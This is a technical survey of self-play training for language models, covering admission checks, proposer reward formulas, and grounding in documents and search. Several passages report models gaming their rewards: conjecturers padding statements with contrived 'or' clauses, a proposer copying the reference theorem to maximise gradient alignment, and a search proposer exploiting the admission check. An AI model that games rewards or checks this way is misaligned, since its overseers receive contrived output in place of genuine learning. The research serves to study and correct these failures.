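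In another run, the check was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. The model scored about the same as in the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it scored 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. Oddly, the same leak from the start did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 0.668. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so chance differences between runs may be large, and the 5% and 40% thresholds are best treated as rough.

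### Which measurements give early warning

The gap between reward and true accuracy changed first, then accuracy on the same kind of task, and finally the mixed average. At a 40% leak, a team that tracked only the mixed average and compared it only with the starting model would have seen nothing wrong. The team would have seen the problem by comparing that average with the strict run's, which reached 0.619.

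The gap is easy to measure when an interpreter is available. The team can run a random sample of the current training tasks, score the solver's answers against the real outputs, and subtract that accuracy from the average reward. Without an interpreter, the team needs answers to the sample from an outside source. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to check R-Zero's labels.

A change in the gap between average agreement reward and accuracy is more informative than the gap's level. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct and the other four are all different. The average agreement reward is 0.58 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the gap (reward minus accuracy) is −0.17 even though the solver is doing well. If all 16 answers are the same wrong one, the gap is 1.

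A rising gap doesn't always mean that collapse is near. In the runs with leaks of 5% to 20%, training-task rewards had diverged from the truth, yet accuracy on new tasks held up. Pu and colleagues suspect that replaying older tasks from the pool protected the model, but they did not test this. It makes sense to inspect the training tasks when the gap is wide, and to stop training if accuracy falls on held-out tasks of the same kind.

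The number of usable tasks can also be misleading. The share of proposals that qualified for training stayed flat up to a 20% leak and rose only in the runs that collapsed.

### Running out of usable tasks

Learning eventually stopped even with a strict check. For the first 160 steps, the proposer kept adding new problems and the solver improved quickly. From then until about step 440, the solver replayed old tasks and improved more slowly, and after that it stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1% of proposals were usable.

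When Pu and colleagues loosened the check, every leak they tried gave a lower final score than no leak. They attribute the shortage to the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, which the proposer could no longer meet. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside or designing the curriculum better. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper with its own experiments on self-play for coding, describes a similar plateau, in which a loop produces more data without increasing how much the solver can learn from it.

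### How far the conclusion holds

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict check is necessary and sufficient for stability, whatever the reward. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat the study as the central finding on self-play, but they describe collapse as the default when either the check or the grounding of the reward fails. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because the checked runs didn't collapse even without a grounded reward.

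The first half of the conclusion needs a qualification because the runs with two ungrounded rewards still relied on Python, which ran every program before it was admitted to training. The solver never received Python's answers, but it trained only on programs for which Python produced one. These runs are evidence that grounding one decision in the loop, whether to admit a program, can be enough for a while. They provide little evidence about a loop with no grounding.

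Other experiments also suggest that good tasks don't prevent training with an agreement reward from eventually failing. Shafayat, He and their colleagues trained models on human-written maths problems, which have definite answers, and the models still collapsed, though some lasted about a thousand steps. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps and had run short of new tasks well before that, so they may have ended before the same failure could appear.

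The second half holds for Python but not for the small language, where unchecked solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting level. Pu and colleagues reply that an interpreter that cannot give ambiguous outputs already serves as a check. That seems right, but it means the need for a separate check depends on the environment. All the evidence also comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of task.

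*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) found the opposite, that the check on solutions mattered more than the check on specifications. Its model writes Rust programs with proofs that they meet a formal specification, and a verifier called Verus checks them. Without the check on solutions, the model trained on everything it wrote, and its success rate on a single attempt, averaged over five runs, fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on one benchmark and by about half on two others. Without the check on specifications, the model did just as well but needed 2.1 times as much computing to generate solutions.

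More than half the proposed specifications were malformed, and no program can satisfy a malformed specification. The model wasted attempts on them, but Verus rejected every attempt, so none became training data. In Pu and colleagues' unchecked runs, by contrast, an answer to a broken task could still earn a reward. An admission check mainly saves computing time unless the grader can reward answers to broken tasks, in which case the check is essential.

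### Admission checks without an interpreter

For most questions in ordinary language, no program can decide whether the question makes sense. R-Zero relies on its agreement filter, which keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among questions that had passed the filter, it was 27.6%.

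The filter therefore made the training data worse, probably because it discards the clearest questions, on which the solver's answers agree most.

To measure how much invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues built two sets of 1,273 questions that shared the same 766 valid ones. The other 507 were invalid in the original set. In the repaired set, GPT-5.6 Sol had corrected them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.91 on seven maths benchmarks after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the original. The untrained model scored 46.17, so the invalid questions removed nearly all the benefit of training.

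R-Quest teaches the solver to reply "INVALID" to a faulty question. The solver first trains on R-Zero questions that GPT-5.6 Sol has labelled. During self-play, it examines each new question nine times. If more than half the replies are "INVALID", the system rejects the question and penalises the proposer. A frozen copy of the base model also checks for repeated tasks.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Best maths average | Maths average after ten rounds |
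|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 34.60 |
| R-Quest | 51.92 | 51.92 |

R-Quest collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only slightly without the repetition check. This fits Pu and colleagues' view that it matters which tasks are admitted to training, and extends it to a check that is itself a trained model. The solver's answers still come from majority votes.

R-Quest's check is partly grounded, because its first training data came from a stronger model, and a small part of the data in every later round comes from that initial set. The check is also strict. By round ten, it caught 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, but its balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. That loss is tolerable when the proposer can write more questions, provided that the rejected valid questions aren't mostly the hard ones.

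Removing the checks hurt other systems less. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a model writes questions for known answers and learns to find those answers by searching. The check keeps a question only if the solver can answer it when given the proposer's search results. With the check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 60.0 on general questions and 41.6 on questions that need several steps. Without it, the averages were 49.5 and 36.7, barely above the untrained model's 48.2 and 36.5.

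In *SPELL* (2025), removing a filter for made-up questions changed individual scores by between +1.2 and −3.0 points. In *SCOPE* (2026), where a proposer writes tasks about documents, removing the quality checks made the proposer drift towards generic tasks unrelated to the document. Total collapse is thus the extreme case, and a loop without a check may stop being worth running even if it doesn't collapse.

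### Programs that run but mean the wrong thing

The solver can still learn something false from a program that passes Pu and colleagues' check. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) used the same base model and a similar task, admitted only programs that ran, and varied where the answer came from.

The untrained model often answered as if Python rounds halves away from zero, so that 54.5 becomes 55. Python rounds them to the nearest even number, which here is 54. On questions that exposed this mistake, the model was wrong 61% of the time. After three rounds of training with answers from Python, the error rate fell to 4% in both runs. When the proposer's claimed outputs were used as the answers, it ended at 67% in one run and 42% in the other. Those loops survived, as Pu and colleagues would predict, but they did not reliably correct the mistake.

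Running a program to get a task's answer doesn't catch mistakes in the program itself. Chauhan and colleagues trained a model to read "at most n" as "less than n", then had it write a one-sentence description of each task and the program that supplied the answer. The solver saw only the description. In all 1,302 tasks the team audited, the program contained the misreading and returned the wrong answer. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the answer program, the rate rose to between 23% and 58%.

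A task could also have a correct answer and still be kept out of training. The team taught the model to count positions from zero, so that it took "the third smallest" to mean the fourth. In the first round of one run, 395 of 428 such tasks had correct answers, but only one task entered training. The rest failed a second admission rule, which kept only tasks that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight. Tasks that the solver gets wrong every time never pass this rule, so its most consistent mistakes are the hardest to correct.

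The tasks that did get through produced a new error. After learning that "at most 7" includes 7, the model began to count the next number above 7 when the list contained no 7. It did this in 18% to 38% of its answers to questions whose limit was missing from the list. Only 4 of the 10,924 "at most" tasks that the proposer wrote in these runs were of this kind, so the model had almost no tasks from which it could learn not to count numbers above the limit.

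An admission check judges tasks one at a time and can't supply missing ones. Chauhan and colleagues asked the proposer for lists without the limit, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check contained one. The proposer often changed the description instead, for example by adding that the limit itself did not count. A correct program for the changed description then gave the same answer as the misreading.

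## Rewarding the proposer for tasks worth solving

A proposer can write valid tasks with correct answers that teach the solver nothing, and neither Lean nor an admission check tests for this. In Go, the opponent supplies the difficulty and every game is practice at winning. A task proposer has no such guarantees, so its reward has to favor tasks that are suitably difficult and give practice at the intended skill.

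Most systems reward difficulty alone. It costs little to measure, since the solver only has to attempt the task a few times.

### Three rewards for difficulty

Let s be the pass rate and p the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The main part of each proposer's reward is:

- **Absolute Zero:** 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1
- **R-Zero:** 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|
- **SPICE:** exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

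Suppose two of ten attempts succeed, or two of ten answers agree. Absolute Zero's reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and R-Zero's is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. SPICE's reward is about 0.67, because s(1 − s) is 0.16, which is 0.09 below its maximum.

| Pass rate (agreement for R-Zero) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
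| 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's formula pays most for tasks that the solver can barely solve. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and no success earns it nothing, so the best-paid tasks are very close to worthless ones. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, and chance partly bears them out. If the solver's true success rate is q, the average reward over eight attempts is

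(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸,

because a very hard task usually produces no success at all. This average is 0.13 at q = 2%, peaks at 0.65 when q is about 26%, and is 0.50 at q = 50%. With 64 attempts the peak moves down to about 6%, so measuring the pass rate more precisely pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

R-Zero's reward depends on how many of the solver's wrong answers match. Suppose two of ten answers are correct. If the eight wrong answers are all different, agreement is 20% and the reward is 0.4. If they are all the same, agreement is 80% and the reward is again 0.4. If exactly five of them are the same, agreement is 50% and the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1, although the solver's accuracy is still 20%.

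SPICE's reward is nearly flat for pass rates around 50%. Any rate from 30% to 70% earns at least 0.92, so the proposer gains little from hitting exactly 50%.

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the 50% target. They cite a lower bound on the distance (KL divergence) between the solver's current policy and the best policy for a question,

distance ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where p is now the success rate and β controls how strongly training is regularised. The bound is largest at 50%, but the distance itself may peak elsewhere. If the best policy is the fully adapted one in He and colleagues' formula for majority-vote training, the distance peaks at a success rate of about 42% when β = 1 and about 10% when β = 0.1. R-Zero also substitutes agreement for success, and the argument concerns only the question at hand, not what solving it does for other questions.

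### What changing the reward does

Liu and colleagues compared four proposer rewards inside SPICE, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The overall benchmark average was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. It was 41.4 with a threshold reward, which is 1 for any task the solver gets right sometimes but not always. They conclude that Absolute Zero's method rewards difficulty as though it were learning value.

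In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced the proposer reward in Absolute Zero with one that peaks at a 50% pass rate, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of that system.

The two results may differ because the two systems grade answers differently. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the reference answers, so even a rare success is correct. In SPICE, the model can misread a document and record a wrong answer, so a reward that is highest for low pass rates may favor faulty questions. Neither team tested this explanation, and differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

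Training the proposer on difficulty adds only a little to benchmark scores. In a rerun of Absolute Zero with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, *CompassPlay* (2026) reports an average of 56.9% on coding benchmarks with the difficulty reward and 55.0% with only the solver's reward. On mathematics, the solver-only run scored slightly higher, at 48.0% compared with 47.7%.

### The right difficulty and too little variety

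A small experiment with Countdown number puzzles shows how a difficulty reward can fail even when every task is valid and the grading is exact. The solver was a language model with half a billion parameters. The proposer was a tiny network that chose only how many numbers a puzzle should contain and how large the numbers and the target should be. A program generated puzzles to match, and a brute-force search discarded any without a solution. The proposer's reward was p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, plus a small bonus for variety.

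The solver's accuracy fell from 48.9% at step 25 to 40.5% at step 100. The same starting model reached 59.0% when it trained on a fixed dataset of puzzles and 49.4% on randomly generated ones. The proposer had settled on a single hard setting, so the solver practised an increasingly narrow range of puzzles. The formula p(1 − p) scores each puzzle separately, so it does not reduce the reward when the proposer repeats one kind of puzzle.

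A larger variety bonus raised accuracy to about 51%, and drawing half of each batch from the fixed dataset raised it to 58.3%. The test contained only 50 puzzles, so that result is indistinguishable from the fixed dataset's 59.0%. The self-made curriculum therefore matched the fixed dataset only when the two were mixed.

To calculate its repetition penalty, R-Zero sorts each batch into groups of questions with similar wording. The full reward is

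max(0, 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| − group size / batch size).

If 32 of 128 questions fall into one group, each loses 0.25.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps these two terms and adds a reward for disagreement between several variants of the solver. Variants that settle on different answers don't all share the same mistake, though an ambiguous question would divide them too. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to examine images, makes the more basic objection that uncertainty measures how confused the solver is, not whether a question calls for a tool or would teach the solver to use one.

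### Self-Guided Self-Play

A proposer needs a goal for the tasks it writes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides one by starting with a fixed list of hard theorems and tests how many a model can prove if it trains for long enough. Its method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been trained extensively on Lean. One copy is the solver, another is the proposer (the Conjecturer), and the third, called the Guide, judges the proposer's work.

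The list contains 3,323 Lean problems. Each round has five steps:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at every target problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
2. For each target that the solver has never proved, the conjecturer writes one related statement that should be easier.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new statement, and Lean checks those proofs too.
4. The Guide scores each new statement against its target.
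5. The solver trains on correct proofs of problems that it proved in no more than half its attempts, and the conjecturer trains on its own reward.

The conjecturer's reward for a statement is

R = (1 − s) × G,

where s is the pass rate and G the Guide's score. The first factor becomes zero if the solver never proved the statement, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of that round. The Guide's score is

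G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes assumptions that its conclusion doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero. The system then rescales the rewards in each round to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the target is a theorem about the sides of a triangle, and the conjecturer proposes the same claim with the sides in order of length. The Guide might give it 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, so G = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it twice in eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 before rescaling. A convoluted statement that the solver proves once in eight attempts has a higher difficulty factor, 0.875, but if its complexity is 4, its reward is 0 because the difficulty factor is multiplied by a G of 0.

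### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues also ran the method with the difficulty factor alone. The share of conjectures whose conclusions joined several claims with "or" rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the target problems. Conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. Lean checked every proof, so the solver was learning from correct proofs of contrived statements.

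An invented example shows why such statements might earn a high reward. "For every whole number n, n² + n is even, or n is prime, or n + 3 divides 12" is true because n² + n is always even. A solver that tries to prove either of the other parts first will fail, which lowers the pass rate and raises the conjecturer's reward. The solver mainly learns to search a cluttered statement for the part it can prove.

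Without a Guide, the conjecturer produced far more statements that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer targets. The number of valid, solvable tasks is therefore a poor measure of a curriculum.

With the Guide, conjectures stayed about as short and simple as the targets. By round 195, one of them was a version of a triangle problem that assumed an ordering of the sides, a case that a proof of the target has to handle. For the last 300 targets that the solver proved, it had trained on more and more of the related conjectures as it got closer to proving each target. This suggests that the conjectures may have helped it reach the targets, although a solver that was improving for other reasons would also prove more conjectures.

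### How much Self-Guided Self-Play gained

To estimate where each method would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the number of outputs the models have generated, R₀ the initial share, A the ceiling, C_mid the midpoint and B the steepness. The ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, and SGS passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

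| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer, no Guide reward | Better than reinforcement learning alone, worse than the trained conjecturer without a Guide |
| No Guide, and a conjecturer that never sees the targets | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

The Guide accounts for a small part of the gain. The difference of 1.6 points is slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fits, about 1.1 points, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered much more. A frozen conjecturer, like the one in AlphaProof, kept its statements sensible, but the solver soon learned to solve the kinds of statements that conjecturer could write.

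After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the larger model made about 13,300 attempts, while SGS had generated 6.3 million outputs by then and trained on the targets throughout. The measure counts any target the solver proved at any point, and it doesn't test the solver on new problems.

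Within 8 million outputs, SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in 4 million. This is a better sign that the conjectures helped. But Bailey and colleagues chose these targets because one ordinary run had failed on them, so a second ordinary run would probably have proved a few as well.

Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot find solutions that the base model would never produce. They gave Absolute Zero models and their base models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the limit is practical rather than absolute. Practice on easier, related theorems could make a very improbable proof likely enough to find, which is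 how SGS is supposed to work.

### The solver can starve the proposer

A reward that depends on the pass rate works only while pass rates vary. Bailey and colleagues also trained the solver with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's outputs soon became nearly identical across attempts, so it proved most statements either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as training with CISPO without conjectures.

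The entropy of a model's outputs, which measures how varied they are, also fell in Chae and colleagues' Absolute Zero runs. It fell more slowly when they froze the proposer, probably because the shared weights then received updates from only one role. The proposer did raise the difficulty of its questions. Among 800 questions from different stages of training, the later ones had lower pass rates and drew longer answers.

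### The outside help behind the Guide

People and other models supplied much of the guidance in the method Bailey and colleagues call self-guided, although its Guide starts from the same model as the solver.

- The targets come from a large public collection of human mathematics problems that a model had translated into Lean. Two other provers removed easy problems, and one of them removed statements it could disprove. GPT-5 mini then removed those it judged unprovable.
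- The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions by hand. They ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the conjectures and told the Guide to mark them down, so its dislike of long "or" statements reflects what people had already noticed.
- The Guide initially followed the required format only 54.7% of the time. Training on 2,048 examples that GPT-4.1 mini had written raised this to over 99%.

The Guide is a learned grader, but its mistakes do limited damage. If it overrates a statement, the solver wastes some practice on it, but Lean still rejects every false proof. Bailey and colleagues expect the frozen Guide to become a problem on the hardest targets, because a useful stepping stone late in training may look different from an early one. They suggest training the Guide on which conjectures came before a breakthrough.

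### Rewarding tasks that move the solver towards a goal

The most direct way to find out whether a task is useful is to train the solver on it and see whether the solver improves elsewhere. SOAR, an earlier method, does this with a copy of the solver, but it takes a lot of compute and gives every task in a group the same reward. In *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR, each step needed 16 extra training runs to produce between two and four different reward values for 256 tasks. After 109 GPU-hours, the solver was worse than when it started. This was a single run of a reimplementation that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence about SOAR's compute requirements than about its accuracy.

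CompassPlay estimates the effect without training a copy. It starts from a set of reference problems with known solutions. The gradient of the solver's loss on those solutions, g_ref, shows how to change the weights to do better on them. A proposed task with a verified solution has a gradient of its own, g. After a small training step of size η on the task,

fall in reference loss ≈ η × (g · g_ref).

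A task with a large gradient could score well here without pointing in a better direction, so the reward uses only the angle between the two:

r = cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖).

If the solver gets each of two tasks right three times in eight, both earn a difficulty reward of 0.625. If their cosines are 0.3 and −0.1, CompassPlay rewards only the first. A task still needs a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 to qualify.

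In the coding experiment, the training tasks were Python puzzles, but the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs, average coding accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 56.9% with Absolute Zero's reward, and mathematics accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 47.7%. The mathematics scores varied by nearly three points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. Calculating gradients also takes time, so at an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours the lead shrank to 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

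### How the proposer learned to copy

The Lean version had no outside reference solutions, so it showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the gradient was to submit the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. In an earlier round, 77.5% were identical to it except for the names. The copies were provable and perfectly aligned with the reference, but they taught the solver nothing new.

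The remedy was to multiply the reward by a measure of novelty:

r = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J),

where J is the overlap between the two statements' symbols, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. A conjecture with an overlap of 0.9 keeps only a tenth of its reward. Copying then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards.

The solver now needed 93 rounds instead of 150 to match the difficulty reward's final total, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150, it had proved 2,031 of SGS's 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. The lead of 21 theorems is small and comes from one run of each method, and the time saving may not be typical. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty alone, by an average of 7.9 theorems, so novelty by itself does not make a strange conjecture useful.

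The coding experiment removes this shortcut by keeping the reference problems out of the proposer's prompt. SGS has to show the conjecturer its targets, but it instructs its Guide to give the lowest relevance score to a conjecture that merely renames the target.

### Learnable information

Gradient alignment evaluates one task at a time. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) considers a whole round of self-made data and argues that the loop keeps improving only if each round offers the model more structure that it can learn.

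They measure this structure with a quantity called epiplexity. Take all the models P that fit within a given size and computing budget, and find the one that minimises

|P| + average of log(1 / P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the model's description and X is the data. The second term is what the model still fails to predict. For the best model, |P| is the epiplexity, the amount of reusable structure, and the rest looks like noise to any model with that budget.

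Ten thousand copies of "2 + 2 = 4" have almost no epiplexity because a very short model predicts them all, and ten thousand random digits have almost none because no model can predict them better than chance. Useful data lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the learner, since a large model may learn a pattern that a small one can't distinguish from randomness. This is a reason to aim for intermediate pass rates, but the pass rate alone is not enough, because a question can divide the solver's answers evenly either when it has a pattern to learn or when it is ambiguous.

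The theory also explains how a model can learn from itself, even though rearranging what its weights already contain adds no information in the ordinary sense. Some tasks are far easier to set than to solve. A proposer can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 to get 2,021,027, then ask the solver to work backwards to the factors. If the numbers are too large, the answer is effectively random to the solver and learning stops.

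Liu, Qi and colleagues derive three requirements from this. First, the solver's improvement has to feed back into the proposer and the grader, for example by using the solver's better solutions as material for new questions. Second, the model's capacity has to grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, or it won't be able to absorb the richer data. Third, the loop has to actively gather information from outside.

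In their measurements on Absolute Zero's three types of coding task, learnable information varied substantially between rounds instead of rising steadily. Using epiplexity as the proposer's reward would take a lot of compute, because the best model would have to be found for every batch. The definition also doesn't account for what the solver is meant to learn, so problems about an invented card game could contain a lot of learnable structure without helping a solver that is meant to prove theorems. No proposer reward can remove the need for the third requirement, because a loop that draws only on its own weights cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

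## Grounding in documents, search results and hidden information

A self-play loop needs a source of new facts, and people have already written most of them down, so several systems give the proposer documents or a search engine. The text doesn't change with the model's beliefs, but it can't grade an answer as Python or Lean can. The model still has to read the text, choose a question and work out the answer.

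### How SPICE turns documents into questions

SPICE draws on 20,000 documents, half of them about mathematics and half chosen for general reasoning. One model plays both roles:

1. The system picks a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens, and the proposer reads it.
2. The proposer chooses a format, either multiple choice with four options or a short answer such as a number, a formula or a name.
3. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. It has up to 1,024 attempts to produce something that the system can parse.
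4. The solver, which never sees the passage, answers the question eight times. A rule-based program compares each attempt with the recorded answer.
5. The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The proposer earns most when half the attempts match, and loses 0.1 for a question that the system can't parse.

The proposer's instructions tell it to write a question that makes sense without the passage and to try solving it, but the system doesn't check whether it did.

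Liu and colleagues show how the questions changed during training. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the proposer at step 50 generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it used the same passage to generate a question about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to compare the sizes and distances to work out how far away the star was.

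### Two claims about loops without documents

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without an outside source should stall. The first, which they call hallucination amplification, is that the model trains on the factual errors in its own questions and answers and carries them into the next round it writes. R-Zero's falling label accuracy is consistent with this, although its questions were also getting harder.

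The second reason is information symmetry. If both roles have the same information, the proposer can't pose a real challenge, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. SPICE creates an asymmetry by showing the passage only to the proposer.

Symmetry between the two roles is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because some tasks, such as Absolute Zero's puzzles, are easier to create than to solve. But a closed loop can't generate questions about facts that neither role has learned.

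SPICE can generate a question about a fact the solver doesn't know, but the solver may not be able to learn it. On a multiple-choice question, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the solver can learn the fact from the reward. If the solver must supply an obscure name instead, all eight attempts will probably fail and it will learn nothing.

### What SPICE achieved

Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero using the public code and tested all the models the same way. They also tried a fixed proposer, a stronger 32-billion-parameter model that wrote questions from the same documents. The scores are averages over seven maths and four general reasoning benchmarks.

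| Starting model | Before training | Fixed 32B proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best on all four models. It beat the fixed proposer even though that proposer was a much larger model, which suggests that adapting the questions to the solver matters more than having a stronger model write them.

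The methods shared a testing protocol but not every training setting. SPICE sampled eight solver answers per question, R-Zero five and Absolute Zero one. R-Zero got worse after five iterations, so Liu and colleagues used its best result.

SPICE's lead in mathematics also depends on which R-Zero run it is compared with. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE averaged 50.6 in maths, while R-Zero averaged 45.0 in this rerun and 49.93 in Huang and colleagues' own experiments. SPICE's lead is clearer in general reasoning, where it averaged 35.0 and the R-Zero rerun averaged 29.9.

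Another reason to be cautious about small margins in these results is that, on OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score equals the best competing score to the decimal on seven of the 11 benchmarks, which is unlikely to be chance.

To isolate the effect of the documents, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without them, and it reached 43.9 and 40.7 respectively. The full system reached 44.9, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to its mix of question formats and its proposer reward. The model started at 35.8, so self-play without documents did not collapse and produced about 60% of the gain seen with documents in this comparison.

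The subject of the documents affected what the model learned. Trained with only the mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 when trained with only the general ones. If the model had only been getting used to the answer format, the choice of documents would probably not have made such a difference.

### Misread passages and false ones

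In SPICE, the proposer can misread a passage and record a wrong answer as the correct one. Suppose a passage says that a tank held 240 litres and that 15% of the water remained after a leak. The proposer asks how much water was lost and records 36 litres, the amount that remained. A solver that correctly answers 204 litres gets no reward, while one that makes the proposer's mistake gets the full reward. If the solver makes that mistake in half its attempts, the proposer also gets its maximum reward.

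The passage may be false. A solver that knows the correct answer would then be trained to give the wrong one, even if the proposer read the passage perfectly.

The eclipse question has a milder version of the problem. From the sizes and the moon's distance given in the question, the star should be about 149.7 million kilometres away, but the recorded answer is 149.6 million, which is the distance the passage gives from the Earth to the Sun. The discrepancy did no harm because the question was multiple-choice and asked for an approximate distance. If the solver had had to supply the number, an exact comparison would have rejected the correct calculation.

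Errors in the answer key also make it harder to tell whether the proposer improved. When Liu and colleagues tested later proposers against a fixed solver, the solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. They interpret this as the questions getting harder, but more wrong answers in the key would also lower the pass rate. They did not measure how often the key's answers were correct.

Finding an answer in a passage should still be easier than solving a problem unaided, so SPICE's labels may well be better than R-Zero's on comparable questions. A human or a stronger model could test this by checking a sample of SPICE's labels against the passages.

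In their later account, Liu and colleagues call the model's interaction with its environment "admittedly thin", because the model only receives a document that a person wrote. They suggest connecting the proposer to a search engine, which could also supply documents newer than the model's training data.

### Starting from a known answer

A search agent is a model that can query a search engine, read the results and search again before answering. In *Search Self-play*, the proposer starts from known answers taken from public training sets, so people supplied part of the supervision even though the method needs no human-written questions.

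The proposer can exploit the admission check, in which the solver answers from the pages that the proposer found. If the proposer has retrieved five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can easily answer by comparing the five dates of birth, but without those pages, the question could refer to anyone who ever lived.

The remedy is to mix in pages from unrelated searches. If one of them describes someone born earlier, the solver gives that name and the question fails the check. The trained model averaged 41.6 on multi-step questions with four unrelated pages and 38.2 with none. But one page gave 36.9 and seven gave 35.9, so the benefit of using exactly four may be partly chance.

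The check establishes that the solver can reach the known answer when given the retrieved pages. A question can still pass if other answers also fit, or if the solver could have answered it from memory.

Training both roles raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 41.5 to 49.5, while training only the solver raised it to 44.2 and training only the proposer raised it to 41.7. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon succeeded about 90% of the time, and its scores on two outside tests then fell.

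### Dr. Zero and questions with several steps

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) does not use known answers. The proposer receives a document and a required number of "hops", the links in a chain of facts. The first hop comes from the document, and each later hop requires a search. The proposer then writes both the question and the answer.

The hop requirement addresses a tendency to generate simple questions. Yue and colleagues gave R-Zero and another earlier method a search tool, then had a Gemini model classify 500 questions from each. Between 93% and 96% had only one hop. 60% of Dr. Zero's prompts specify two to four hops, although the resulting questions may not need that many.

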